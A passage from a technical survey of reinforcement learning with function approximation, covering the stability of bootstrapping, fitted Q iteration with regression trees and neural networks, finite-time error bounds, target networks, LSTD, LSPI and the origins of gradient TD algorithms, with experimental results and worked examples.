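The features came from a CMAC, an approximator that lays several offset grids over the state space. Each state falls into one tile of every grid, and its value is the sum of those tiles' weights. A single grid would be state aggregation. Using several distinguishes states more finely, while each update still affects only nearby states. The puddle task used five grids of 5 × 5 tiles, and the illustrated run on the car task used ten of 9 × 9. Sutton also trained a simulated two-link robot to swing up like a gymnast on a bar. This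 task had four state variables, and some of its 48 grids ignored one or more of them, which kept the total to 18,648 tiles.

Sutton then varied λ to test the suggestion that using actual outcomes would fix the instability. He measured the average number of steps per trial over the first 20 trials for the car task and the average cost over the first 40 trials for the puddle task, with 30 runs of each. He added results from two other studies, one on predicting where a random walk ends and one on balancing a pole. In all four tasks, performance was best at an intermediate λ, deteriorated rapidly as λ approached 1, and was worst at 1. He concluded that there was little reason to avoid bootstrapping.

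For the two control tasks, these averages measure how quickly the program learns and do not test the theoretical long-run advantage of full returns. Sutton's program with λ = 1 also differed from Grow-Support. It learned from the returns of a changing policy, including its early wandering, whereas Grow-Support accepts only rollouts that pass its test. When Wang and Dietterich later tuned both methods on the car task, the best policy from Grow-Support took 93 steps and the best from sarsa(λ) with a CMAC took 103, compared with an optimum of 88.

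Sutton's success also does not show which of his changes prevented divergence. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) listed four changes: slightly different tasks, an approximator that generalises less, sarsa instead of value iteration, and states sampled along the program's own path instead of uniformly. They suspected the sampling was particularly important but called for more careful research. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem supports that suspicion for a fixed policy, though Sutton's policy kept changing.

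### Combining returns with Bellman errors

A program can also combine observed returns and the Bellman error in one objective. Wang and Dietterich did this with BFBP, an algorithm for deterministic tasks that stores the best path found so far, explores one-step departures from it, and fits the approximator to the observed returns. On the car task, they counted how many parameter settings led to the optimal policy. Fitting returns alone succeeded in 52 of 1,280 settings, and minimising the Bellman error alone succeeded in 1 of 1,297. Using both terms succeeded in 163 of 1,295 settings when the Bellman error had a weight of 10, but in none when the weight was 1,000.

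Baird and Moore, in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998), combined a value error with direct improvement of the policy. Their method is called VAPS, for Value And Policy Search. At each step of a trial it counts the error

(1 − β) × ½(Bellman residual)² + β × (b − discounted reward)

where β is between 0 and 1 and b is a constant. At β = 0 the program minimises the residual. At β = 1 it uses only observed rewards and becomes REINFORCE, an earlier method that adjusts a policy without learning values.

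Descent on the residual was guaranteed to converge only while the proportions of updates stayed fixed. In VAPS the current policy determines those proportions, and the gradient includes the effect of each weight on the policy and therefore on the states the program will visit. Estimating this effect requires the probabilities of the program's own actions but not the transition probabilities.

Baird and Moore claimed that the expected total error per trial converges with probability one, even while the policy changes and the program cannot fully observe the state. The result requires that the weights stay bounded, the learning rate approach zero, and the policy change smoothly with the weights, which rules out a policy that switches abruptly when two actions tie. The error may settle at a local minimum, and for β below 1 an unbiased gradient still needs double sampling if transitions are random.

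Baird and Moore tested VAPS on a small problem in which two states share their weights, so that ordinary sarsa never converges. At β = 0 the method converged, but the two actions at the start ended up with equal Q-values, so it could not learn the better one. At β = 1 it found the optimal policy slowly, because it had no value function to store what it had learned about a long chain of states near the end. Intermediate values of β were much faster than either extreme.

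Convergence of this combined error does not imply a good policy. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues objected in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000) that VAPS converges to a locally optimal policy only if all the weight is on reward. In that case VAPS is the same as REINFORCE, which they described as much slower than methods that learn values.

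## Fitted Q iteration

Fitted Q iteration learns from a record of transitions, which is often all a program has. It doesn't need a simulator, as Grow-Support does, or runs of the policy being evaluated, as full returns do. It still uses bootstrapped targets, but computes them all from the previous estimate and holds them fixed while it fits the next one. Each round is then an ordinary regression problem, so a designer can use almost any regression method, but whether the rounds converge depends on that method.

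### The algorithm

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, start from a stored set of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The transitions may come from one long run or many short ones, under any policy. The program sets Q₀ to zero everywhere. In round k, it computes a target for every stored transition,

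y = r + γ max Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. It then runs a regression with the pairs (s,a) as inputs and the targets y as outputs. The fitted function is Qₖ. The next round uses the same inputs with new targets, and the regression starts afresh. After the last round, the program acts by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q₁ estimates the immediate reward, and Qₖ estimates the best return over k steps. Ernst and colleagues named this procedure fitted Q iteration in 2005. They had described it in an earlier paper on extending the time horizon step by step.

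Fitted Q iteration needs only one sampled next state per transition, even when transitions are random. The target y is a noisy sample whose average is (TQₖ₋₁)(s,a), and least-squares regression estimates that average. Unlike in Baird's method, the variance of y does not shift the minimum of the squared error, because y does not depend on the weights being fitted.

Deciding when to stop is harder. If the rewards are at most R in size, the policy derived from the exact k-step function falls short of the optimal return by at most 2γᵏR/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.95 and R = 1, this bound is still about 62 after 50 rounds, which is useless if no return can exceed 1. Stopping when successive estimates hardly differ can also end the process too early. On one of Ernst and colleagues' tasks, the change from round to round shrank at first, grew again from round 5 and peaked at round 19, because the distant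 reward took that long to affect the estimates for the states that made up most of the data.

### What freezing the targets achieves

In TD(0) and Q-learning, every update changes the weights and therefore the targets of later updates. Fitted Q iteration holds the targets fixed during each fit, so increases in the estimates cannot raise the targets during that fit. Each least-squares fit has a definite minimum, and the program can use any method to find it, including methods without a gradient, such as regression trees.

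The feedback returns when the program computes new targets. The two-state example has only one action, so fitted Q iteration is the same there as fitted value iteration. With the targets frozen, each fit is exact and stable, but the weight still grows by 14 per cent from one round to the next, so the sequence of rounds is as unstable as before.

### Trees that average their targets

Ernst and colleagues used regression trees to control the sequence of rounds. A tree divides the inputs by a series of tests, such as whether the speed is below some threshold, until few training examples remain in each region, or leaf. For a new input, it predicts the mean target of the examples in the same leaf. An ensemble averages the predictions of many trees, usually 50 in these experiments.

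If the trees keep the same tests in every round, the weights of the targets in each prediction also stay the same. The ensemble is then an averager, and the iteration converges by Gordon's argument. Two of the five tree methods in the study meet this condition. A kd-tree splits the examples at the median of each variable in turn, and totally randomized trees split at random. Neither uses the targets to choose its tests, so the program builds the trees once and then only updates the means in the leaves.

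Pruned CART, tree bagging and Extra-Trees choose tests that separate high targets from low ones, so they rebuild the trees whenever the targets change. Pruned CART builds a single tree, while the other two build ensembles. Tree bagging gives each tree its own random resample of the data. Extra-Trees gives every tree all the data but considers only a few random tests at each split.

Rebuilding the tree breaks the convergence proof because a small change in the targets can change the weights. Suppose a tree can make only one split, and three examples have targets 0, 4.9 and 10. The best split groups the middle example with the first, so its prediction is 2.45. If its target rises to 5.1, the best split groups it with the last, and its prediction rises to 7.55. Raising one target by 0.2 has raised a prediction by 5.1, so the fit is not a non-expansion.

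The estimates nevertheless stay bounded, because a prediction is an average of the current targets whatever the tests. No estimate can therefore exceed R plus γ times the largest estimate of the previous round. If the estimates start at zero, they can never exceed R/(1−γ), though they may keep fluctuating within that range.

### The experiments of 2005

Ernst and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated control problems. The most detailed comparison used a version of the car-on-a-hill task. Reaching the top at an acceptable speed earned a reward of 1, while going off the other end or driving too fast earned −1. The discount factor γ was 0.95. Taking random actions from the bottom of the valley for 1,000 episodes produced 58,090 transitions, of which only 18 reached the top successfully.

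The table shows the discounted return of the policy after 50 rounds, averaged over a grid of starting states. An optimal policy scores 0.36. For kd-trees and nearest neighbours, the table gives the result with the best leaf size or number of neighbours.

| Regression method | Proof of convergence | 1,000 episodes | 300 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kd-tree | Yes | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
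| Totally randomized trees | Yes | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | Yes | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Pruned CART | No | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| Tree bagging | No | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Extra-Trees | No | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The two ensembles that rebuild their trees did best on the larger data sets, although neither has a convergence proof. Their policies kept changing from round to round, but Ernst and colleagues report that even the worst Extra-Trees policies in these fluctuations were better than those from the methods guaranteed to converge. With 100 episodes, the data contained only two successful arrivals. Tree bagging leaves each transition out of about a third of its resamples, so many of its trees were missing at least one of these arrivals.

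Using the targets to choose tests also allows a tree to ignore useless variables. Adding up to ten random variables to the two that describe the car barely reduced the performance of Extra-Trees and tree bagging. The performance of nearest neighbours fell fastest, because the random variables affect the distances between states.

Grids did worse than the best ensembles. A grid with one value per cell reached 0.21 at its best resolution, and a piecewise-linear grid reached 0.25. But on a 12 × 12 piecewise-linear grid, the estimates diverged to infinity. Interpolation on a grid is an averager when the program computes targets at the grid points. Here the transitions lay elsewhere, and the program chose the grid-point values by least squares, which can give some targets negative weights.

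Q-learning with the same cell-based grids scored at most 0.04 after using each transition once, and reached 0.23 with ten times as many episodes. It scored lower than fitted Q iteration because it learned less from each transition. Ernst and colleagues note that if Q-learning replayed the same data indefinitely with suitably shrinking step sizes, it would reach the same estimates as fitted Q iteration on such a grid.

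A harder task was to swing up a two-link robot with four state variables. The experimenters compared two data sets. One contained 193,237 transitions from random actions, and only 21 of its 2,000 episodes reached the goal. The other contained 154,345 transitions, collected by running fitted Q iteration after every 100 episodes and mostly following the resulting policy in the next 100. Extra-Trees scored 0.0447 with this smaller set and 0.0107 with the random one, because the random data held little information about good trajectories.

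The last two tasks used a simulated bicycle. From 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending in a fall, the program stored about 98,000 transitions. With Extra-Trees, 300 episodes were enough to learn a policy that kept the bicycle upright for 500 seconds in all 90 test runs. No single-tree method ever did this. When the bicycle also had to reach a goal a kilometre away, the final policy succeeded in all 90 runs. Between rounds 230 and 240, however, successes fell from 90 to 62, even though the average return rose slightly. Such drops tended to disappear with more data, but they show why the lack of convergence can matter to a user who has to pick one round's policy.

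### Neural fitted Q iteration

*Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) replaced the trees with a neural network. Riedmiller attributed the slow and unreliable learning of such networks to their shared weights, because an update for one state can destroy what the network has learned about others. In his experience, on-line Q-learning with a network typically took tens of thousands of episodes. His method trains the network on all stored transitions together, so the old data help keep the other values from changing while the network learns from the new data. Because the targets are fixed, he could also use Rprop, a fast batch training method that needs little tuning.

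The networks had two hidden layers of five units each. In the first task, the program had to keep a pole upright despite random disturbances by pushing it left, right or not at all. The training data came from random pushes, which let the pole fall after about six steps. Riedmiller repeated the experiment 50 times for each amount of data and counted the repetitions in which the learned policy balanced the pole for 300 seconds in every test. With 50 episodes, or about 300 transitions, 23 repetitions succeeded. With 100 episodes 44 did, and with 200 all 50 did. Collecting 200 episodes on a real pole would take two minutes. For comparison, he cited Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr's result that Q-learning with stored transitions and linear features took about 750 episodes to reach a similar balancing time.

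In a second task, a version of the car on a hill, the program collected its own data by following its current estimates and ran one round of fitting after each episode. Riedmiller also added artificial training examples from the goal region with a target cost of zero, which fixed the network's output there. In all 20 repetitions, the program found a policy that reached the goal from each of 1,000 random starting positions. This took an average of 71 episodes and 2,777 steps, but the number of steps ranged from 356 to 10,054. These counts exclude the tests from all the starting positions needed to confirm that a policy had succeeded, which are easy to run in a simulator but laborious on a real machine.

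Riedmiller gave no proof of convergence, and Boyan and Moore had seen a neural network diverge on a similar car task. The output unit of Riedmiller's network could only produce values between 0 and 1, so the estimates could not grow without limit, but that does not ensure that they converge or are accurate.

### A bound that does not require convergence

If the estimates need not converge, one can still ask how good the policy is after a given number of rounds. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, answered this for the version that stores state values V and has a simulator. In each of K rounds, the program draws N states from a distribution μ and simulates every action M times from each. It averages the M outcomes to compute a target and fits a function from a chosen class F. Let π be the policy that acts greedily on the final estimate. With probability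 at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

‖V* − V^π‖ ≤ [2γ/(1−γ)²] · c̄^(1/p) · d(TF, F) + sampling error + O(γᴷVmax)

The left side is the loss in return compared with an optimal policy, averaged over a distribution ρ of starting states. The fit minimises the p-th power of the error, so p = 2 for least squares. Vmax is the largest possible value, and O(γᴷVmax) is the error from stopping after K rounds, which quickly becomes negligible as K grows.

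The quantity d(TF, F) is the inherent Bellman error. For each function g in the class, one applies T and measures the distance from Tg to the nearest function in the class. The inherent Bellman error is the largest of these distances:

d(TF, F) = sup over g in F of [inf over f in F of ‖f − Tg‖]

The inherent Bellman error measures how well the class can represent its own updates, which is different from how well it can represent the true values. In the two-state example, the class contains the correct value function, but at a weight of θ the best fit misses its targets by a root mean square of 0.60θ. This error grows with θ without limit, so the inherent Bellman error is infinite and the bound correctly allows for divergence. If the class contained only the zero function, its inherent Bellman error would be zero, because T leaves that function unchanged. Adding a feature can therefore increase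 the inherent Bellman error, whereas in ordinary regression a larger class always fits the target at least as closely.

The factor c̄ measures how far the data differ from the states that policies reach. Let c(m) be the largest ratio, at any state, between the probability of being there after m steps and the state's probability under μ, for any sequence of policies. Then

c̄ = (1−γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m)

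is a weighted average of these ratios over m. If only 1 per cent of the samples lie in a region where some policy can spend nearly all its time, the ratio there is close to 100, and with least squares a c̄ of 100 multiplies the error by 10. If that region has no samples at all, the bound is infinite. The condition is strict because it covers every sequence of policies, including those that nobody would want to follow.

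The sampling error has two parts. Up to constants, they are

[v(log N + log(K/δ))/N]^(1/2p) + [(log(N|A|) + log(K/δ))/M]^(1/2)

where |A| is the number of actions and v is the pseudo-dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility that for linear functions grows in proportion to the number of features. The first part arises because the program sees only N states. The second arises because it takes the maximum of M-sample averages, which on average is too high. For least squares, with the best division between N and M, the total sampling error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 64 times as many. A comparable bound for ordinary regression shrinks with the fourth root, so there 16 times as many suffice. Munos and Szepesvári thought that storing Q instead of V could remove the extra cost, because the maximum then applies to a known function at each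 next state.

At γ = 0.95, the factor 2γ/(1−γ)² is 760, so the bound is mainly useful for understanding what affects the error. It covers least-squares fitting and neural networks, which the averager proofs exclude, and it holds even if the estimates do not converge. But it requires the function class to approximate every update closely, whereas an averager only has to approximate the optimal value function well. Munos and Szepesvári showed that this requirement can be met if rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. T then turns any bounded function into a smooth one, so the inherent Bellman error goes to zero if the class grows with the data and can approximate all smooth functions.

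They also found that the program can reuse one set of samples in every round without serious harm, and that reuse is more efficient when γ is close to 1. This brings the analysis closer to learning from stored data, where reuse is unavoidable. But after the first round, the targets depend on the same samples used to fit them. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (Antos, Munos and Szepesvári, 2007) illustrates the danger with a target function that switches between −1 and 1 at random and arbitrarily fast, so that the program cannot learn it from any amount of data. The proof therefore has to limit how complicated the possible targets can be.

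Continuous actions make fitted Q iteration harder, because maximizing over infinitely many actions can turn a simple class of Q-functions into one that no program can learn. Antos and colleagues replaced the exact maximum with a search through a restricted set of policies. They proved a finite-time bound for this variant. The bound applies to a single recorded run, provided the policy that produced the run had a positive chance of trying every action in every state.

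### The costs of storing and refitting

TD(0) can discard each transition after using it, but fitted Q iteration stores them all, so its memory use grows in proportion to the data. Its computation time grows faster than the data. Ernst and colleagues ran 50 rounds with Extra-Trees on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, which took 197 seconds for 10,000 transitions and 443 seconds for 20,000. With a kd-tree, whose structure stays fixed, the larger set took 2 seconds. With nearest neighbours, it took more than four and a half hours when the program repeated the search in every round, and 332 seconds when it stored the results of the first search.

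*Tree-Based On-Line Reinforcement Learning* notes a related limitation. The program has to build or update an ensemble in each round, so the method works only on batches of stored data. Ernst and colleagues' robot experiment and Riedmiller's car experiment partly avoided this by alternating between collecting data and refitting. This also improves coverage, because each new policy can visit states that the earlier data missed. A program that has only a fixed record cannot collect the missing transitions, and freezing the targets does not supply them.

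### Target networks and the number of steps per target

Riedmiller's method led towards deep reinforcement learning. His web page *data efficient rl* lists a 2010 successor, Deep Fitted Q, which he and Sascha Lange used to control a toy race car from camera images. In 2013, he, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used a variant of Q-learning to train a convolutional network on the screen images of seven Atari games (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

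Refitting a large network completely whenever the targets change takes a lot of computation. Deep Q-learning with a target network instead takes a limited number of gradient steps towards targets computed from a delayed copy of the weights, then refreshes the copy and repeats. This is the ordinary semi-gradient update if the copy is refreshed after every step, and fitted Q iteration if there are enough steps to finish the fit before each refresh.

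*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) makes this relationship exact for linear features. For a fixed policy, TD, fitted Q iteration and the versions between them all try to solve the same equation, Aθ = b. If the program takes t average gradient steps of size α for each set of targets, the result is

θ ← θ + Pₜ(b − Aθ),  Pₜ = α[I + (I − αC) + … + (I − αC)^(t−1)]

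where C is again the matrix E[φφᵀ]. The matrix Pₜ is called a preconditioner. It changes the path of the iteration but not the solution. With t = 1 it is αI, which gives TD(0). As t increases it approaches C⁻¹, provided that C is invertible and α is small enough, and this gives the full least-squares refit.

More steps per target can help, hurt or make no difference to stability, as three small examples show:

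| Example, with γ = 0.95 | One step per target | Several steps | Complete refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state example | Diverges | Diverges | Diverges |
| Baird's star problem, α = 0.01 | Diverges | Converges from three steps | Converges |
| State 2 has feature −2 and no data, α = 0.1 | Converges | Converges up to eleven steps | Diverges |

In the two-state example, taking t steps on each set of targets multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.14[1 − (1 − 2.5α)ᵗ], which is above 1 for any number of steps. With α = 0.1, the weight grows by 3.5 per cent after one step per target and by 13 per cent after ten. A target network therefore slows the growth per step but cannot stop it.

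In the star problem, a complete refit is safe, but a single step fails because it also raises the value of state 6. If the program keeps the targets fixed for longer, later steps correct this increase before the program uses it to compute new targets. At this step size, three sweeps through the states are barely enough.

In the last example, state 2 has a feature of −2 instead of 2, and the data contain only the transition from state 1 to state 2. The value of state 1 is θ and its target is 0.95 × (−2θ) = −1.9θ. A complete refit sets the weight to −1.9θ, so the weight changes sign and nearly doubles in size every round. A single step with α = 0.1 moves it only part of the way, to 0.71θ. Four steps bring it almost exactly to the correct value of zero, but twelve overshoot so far that the iteration diverges. If the data covered both states equally, a complete refit would multiply the weight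 by 0.38 and converge, so taking many steps is harmful here only because transitions are missing.

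## Solving for the fixed point with least squares

TD(0) and fitted Q iteration solve Aθ = b through repeated updates, which can diverge. Least-squares temporal-difference learning, or LSTD, estimates A and b from data and solves the equation directly, so it has no step size and no sequence of updates that could diverge. However, A has one row and one column per feature, so memory grows with the square of the number of features. The solution is also unreliable when A is close to singular.

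### How LSTD works

For every observed transition with reward r, from a state with features φ to one with features φ′, the program updates two running sums:

A ← A + φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ,  b ← b + φr

When it needs the weights, it solves Aθ = b. The sums differ from the averages only by the number of transitions, which cancels.

*Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning* (Bradtke and Barto, 1996) derived the method from regression. If the features can represent the true values, the expected reward equals θ·(φ − γE[φ′]). Regressing the rewards on φ − γφ′ gives biased weights, because the observed φ′ comes from only a sample of the possible next states and is therefore a noisy estimate of E[φ′]. This regression minimises the average squared TD error, which in the game of winning and losing states gave the winning state a value of 5.26 instead of 10.

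Statisticians handle noisy inputs with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with its noise. The current features φ qualify, because the next state is chosen at random only after the program has observed them. Ordinary regression makes the errors uncorrelated with φ − γφ′, whereas LSTD makes them uncorrelated with φ. This gives Aθ = b, the condition for the TD fixed point, and requires only one next state per transition. In the game, LSTD gives the winning state a value of 10.

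Boyan (2002), in *Technical Update*, gave a shorter derivation that covers every λ. He wrote the average change TD(λ) makes to the weights as an expression and solved for the weights that make it zero. In the resulting solution, the eligibility trace z replaces the first φ in each sum. At λ = 1 the result is the same as a linear regression on full returns, but the program does not have to store a run while it waits for the outcome.

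Boyan also showed that A is a record of the observed transitions. Suppose the program uses a table and has seen state 1 lead three times to state 2 and once to state 3. The row of A for state 1 then has 4 on the diagonal, −3γ in the column for state 2 and −γ in the column for state 3. Solving Aθ = b gives the exact values for a process with those transition frequencies. With fewer features than states, A is a compressed version of this record.

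### Why there is nothing to diverge

Unlike the corrections in TD(0), the two sums in LSTD do not depend on the current weights, so an error in the weights cannot grow through repeated updates. More data make the averages more accurate, and the solution approaches the TD fixed point as long as the true A is invertible. This holds even when A has eigenvalues with negative real parts, which would make TD(0) diverge.

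In the two-state example, a transition from state 1 adds 1 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.9 to A, and one from state 2 adds 2 × (2 − 1.9) = 0.2. All rewards are zero, so b stays at zero. After a single transition from state 1, the equation is −0.9θ = 0, so LSTD returns the correct weight of zero.

The least-squares solution does not depend on the initial weights or the scale of the features. If a designer measures one feature in millimetres instead of metres, its weight becomes a thousand times smaller and the estimated values stay the same, whereas TD(0) would need a new step size.

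### When A is nearly singular

In the two-state example with a general discount factor γ, A is (5 − 6γ)/2, which is zero at γ = 5/6. At that value, every weight satisfies the equation if all rewards are zero. If the step from state 1 to state 2 instead earns a reward of 1, the equation has no solution.

Discount factors near 5/6 also cause problems. Let γ = 0.83, keep the reward of 1, and suppose the program has 100 transitions. If 50 of them start in state 2, LSTD gives a weight of 50. With 49 it gives −150, and with 51 it gives about 21. The best fit is 0.2. Chance typically shifts the split by about five in a sample of this size, so the estimate is almost meaningless. With a larger sample the estimate would settle at 50, which is still a poor fit because the TD fixed point itself is far from the true values here.

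Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, note that for linearly independent features A is singular at only finitely many discount factors, because its determinant is a polynomial in γ whose degree is at most the number of features. The chosen γ is therefore unlikely to equal one of these values exactly, but with many features there may be many to avoid. If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the true A is positive definite and so never singular. The estimated A can still be singular early on, because each transition raises its rank by at most one. With 1,000 features, the estimate cannot be inverted until there are at least 1,000 transitions.

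The usual repair is regularisation, which adds a small constant η to each diagonal entry of the averaged matrix:

(A + ηI)θ = b

With η = 0.1, the three samples above give weights of 5.3, 4.5 and 4.0 instead of −150, 50 and 21. The estimates are steady but biased, and more data will not remove the bias if η stays fixed. The bias also affects problems that did not need η. Suppose γ = 0.95, the process has settled in state 2, and that state earns 0.1 per step. Its true value is 2 and the correct weight is 1. A and b are both 0.2, so η = 0.1 lowers the weight to 0.67.

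When A has negative eigenvalues, regularisation can make the LSTD solution worse. With both states weighted equally, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for leaving state 1, A is −0.35 and LSTD gives −1.43. Adding 0.1 to A changes the solution to −2, which is further from the best fit of 0.2, and adding 0.35 makes A singular.

A program can instead add the constant only once, to the initial sum. The constant then becomes a smaller share of the sum as transitions accumulate, and the bias fades. Boyan used singular value decomposition, which identifies combinations of weights that A barely affects and can leave them out of the solution. Leaving them out also introduces a bias if the true solution depends on them.

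### What the matrix costs

With n features, TD(0) stores n weights and needs about n operations per transition. LSTD stores n² entries and needs about n² operations to add a transition, plus about n³ each time it solves for the weights. Bradtke and Barto's recursive version avoids solving repeatedly by updating the inverse of A directly, which takes about n² operations per transition. However, if the matrix becomes singular at any step, all later results are wrong, whereas ordinary LSTD recovers as more data arrive.

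The table leaves out constant factors and assumes eight bytes per number. The second row is for a Go evaluation function with 63,303 parameters, and the third is for Sutton and colleagues' computer Go example, which has a million features.

| Features | Memory for TD(0) | Memory for A | Operations to add a transition | Operations to solve once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 kilobytes | 8 megabytes | 1 million | 1 billion |
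| 63,303 | 0.5 megabytes | 32 gigabytes | 4 billion | 250 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 8 megabytes | 8 terabytes | 1 trillion | 10¹⁸ |

At 100 billion operations per second, solving the system once takes a hundredth of a second with 1,000 features, about 42 minutes with 63,303, and almost four months with a million. With n features, incremental variants such as iLSTD reduce the time per step to about n operations, but Sutton and colleagues point out that they still need memory for n² numbers.

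LSTD needs less data than TD(λ). Bradtke and Barto compared their recursive version of LSTD with a normalised form of TD(λ) on random chains, using as many features as states. They searched for the best settings for TD(λ), while LSTD had no step size to set. On a chain of five states, LSTD converged at least twice as fast at every noise level. On a chain of fifty, TD(λ) did not reach the required accuracy with any setting they tried.

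Boyan's backgammon test also measured computing time. The task was to predict how much one fixed program would win against another, using 15 features of the position. With these features and their products, 136 weights in all, LSTD ran markedly slower than TD(λ) on a 296 MHz computer. But it needed so many fewer games that, after about ten seconds, its error fell below that of the best TD(λ) run. Boyan solved for the weights only once every 50 games. He did not count the time spent playing, and including it would have favoured LSTD further.

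### Least-squares policy iteration

LSTD evaluates a fixed policy. To improve a policy, a program needs to compare actions, which state values allow only with a model of where each action leads. Lagoudakis and Parr therefore applied LSTD to Q-values, with features φ(s,a) of both state and action. For each stored transition (s, a, r, s′), the program adds

φ(s,a)[φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,π(s′))]ᵀ to A and φ(s,a)r to b

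where π is the policy under evaluation. The policy affects only the action it would choose in s′. The data can therefore come from any other policy, and the program can use them again for each new one. Only A has to be recomputed.

Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) alternates between two steps. It solves for the Q-values of the current policy, then forms the next policy by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every state. It stops when the weights hardly change between rounds. The program doesn't need to store the policy separately because it can compute the best action from the weights when needed. Each round of LSPI estimates the current policy's value over the whole future, whereas fitted Q iteration extends its estimates by one step per round.

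If LSPI estimates the Q-values of each policy it evaluates to within ε, its policies eventually fall short of the optimum by at most 2γε/(1−γ)². Lagoudakis and Parr conclude that LSPI is stable, since it either converges or oscillates among policies within this bound. But the bound is small only if ε is small, and with off-policy data the TD fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the true values.

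### Experiments with chains and a bicycle

The first test of LSPI was a chain of four states in which the two middle states earn a reward of 1. The actions left and right succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the program the other way. An earlier method that combined LSTD for state values with a model had oscillated between always going left and always going right. LSPI used the same quadratic features, with separate weights for each action, and usually found the optimal policy in four or five rounds from as few as 25 random steps.

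On a chain of 50 states with rewards only in states 10 and 41, the features limited how good a policy LSPI found. With 10,000 random steps and polynomials of degree 4, LSPI settled after six rounds on a policy that resembled the optimal one. With 22 bell-shaped features spread along the chain, it found the optimal policy in seven rounds.

Lagoudakis and Parr then replaced the TD fixed point with the residual minimum, using a simulator to draw the second sample of the next state. The value estimates looked close to the true values, but the policies did not converge and were worse than those from LSPI with either set of features. Lagoudakis and Parr conjectured, without proof, that the TD fixed point better preserves the relative sizes of the values, which determine the choice of action.

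In the bicycle task, the program had to balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away. It had five actions and 20 features for each, so the matrix A had only 10,000 entries. The data came from episodes of at most 20 random steps. With 5,000 episodes, LSPI's policies reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time, and a few runs produced excellent policies from only 500. LSPI typically converged in six to eight rounds. Q-learning with the same type of features never reached the goal, even after 100 passes through the data with the best learning rate the experimenters could find.

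This success depended on several design choices. The program received extra rewards for approaching the goal and for reducing the bicycle's tilt. The experimenters cut the episodes short because most later steps came from falls that no action could prevent. They chose a discount factor of 0.8, which seemed to make learning more robust. This may be partly because a lower discount factor keeps A closer to the matrix C = E[φφᵀ], which is invertible when the features are independent and the data cover them.

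Q-learning did better than LSPI in a task of balancing a pole for up to 3,000 steps. LSPI's policies averaged about 2,850 steps after 1,000 random episodes, while Q-learning with 100 passes through the data averaged close to 3,000 after about 400. Lagoudakis and Parr attributed Q-learning's result to the bell-shaped features, which all have similar sizes and so suit a single learning rate.

### Removing the variance with a second function

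Lagoudakis and Parr needed a simulator to test the residual minimum. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2007) showed how to use a residual objective with a single recorded trajectory.

With one next state per transition, minimising the squared TD error also penalises the variance of the target. Antos and colleagues estimate this variance with an auxiliary function h and subtract it. For a given Q, the target of each transition is y = r + γQ(s′,π(s′)), and the objective is

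L(Q) = average of [y − Q(s,a)]² − min over h of the average of [y − h(s,a)]²

The function h is the best prediction of the targets from the current state and action, so its error is an estimate of their variance. The program searches for the Q that minimizes the difference between Q's error and h's.

In the game of winning and losing states, the correct values of 10 and −10 give a mean squared TD error of 90.25 at the start. The best h at the start is zero, which gives the same error, so the difference is zero. The biased values of 5.26 and −5.26 reduce the error at the start to about 25, but they reduce the error of h by the same amount. In the final states, the biased values differ from the rewards by 4.74, while h predicts the rewards exactly, so the difference is 22.5. Minimizing the difference therefore gives the correct values without a second sample.

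The result depends on which functions h can represent. In the example where A1 and A2 share a feature, h also has to give both states the same value. With B at 1 and C at 0, h misses the targets by ½, as Q does, so the difference is zero and the minimum is at the TD fixed point rather than at ¾ and ¼. In general, if Q and h are linear in the same features, L subtracts both the variance and the part of the residual that the features cannot represent. This leaves the mean squared projected Bellman error, and the method becomes equivalent to LSPI. A more flexible h brings the objective closer to the true Bellman error. But if h is flexible enough to match every sampled target, there is no error to subtract, and the original bias returns.

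Antos and colleagues proved a bound on the performance of the resulting policies after a finite number of samples from one trajectory. Their later paper on continuous actions reviews this result and adds that LSPI can therefore be made consistent, meaning that its loss compared with an optimal policy can approach zero as the data grow. This requires sufficiently varied data and a sufficiently smooth problem. The bound grows with the square of the number of actions, so it does not cover continuous actions.

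## Gradient temporal-difference algorithms

LSTD finds the TD fixed point from off-policy data, but with a million features its matrix takes up terabytes. TD(0) needs only megabytes but can diverge. In 2008 and 2009, Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced three algorithms, GTD, GTD2 and TDC, which reach the same fixed point with about twice the memory and computation of TD(0). The algorithms use gradient descent on an error that is zero at the fixed point, and need only one next state per transition.

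*A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei, 2008) named four properties that are desirable to combine: off-policy updates, temporal-difference learning, linear function approximation, and computation that grows only linearly with the number of features. Stability is fairly easy to obtain if one of them is dropped. Averagers restrict the approximator, full returns eliminate bootstrapping, and LSTD requires more than linear computation. Baird's residual gradient keeps all four properties, but it needs double sampling and minimises a different error.

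The danger they wanted to remove was still mostly theoretical. They knew of no application in which the weights had diverged outright, and practitioners often used Q-learning with linear features despite the counterexamples. But they suspected the same instability was causing less obvious problems.

### Descent on the average TD update

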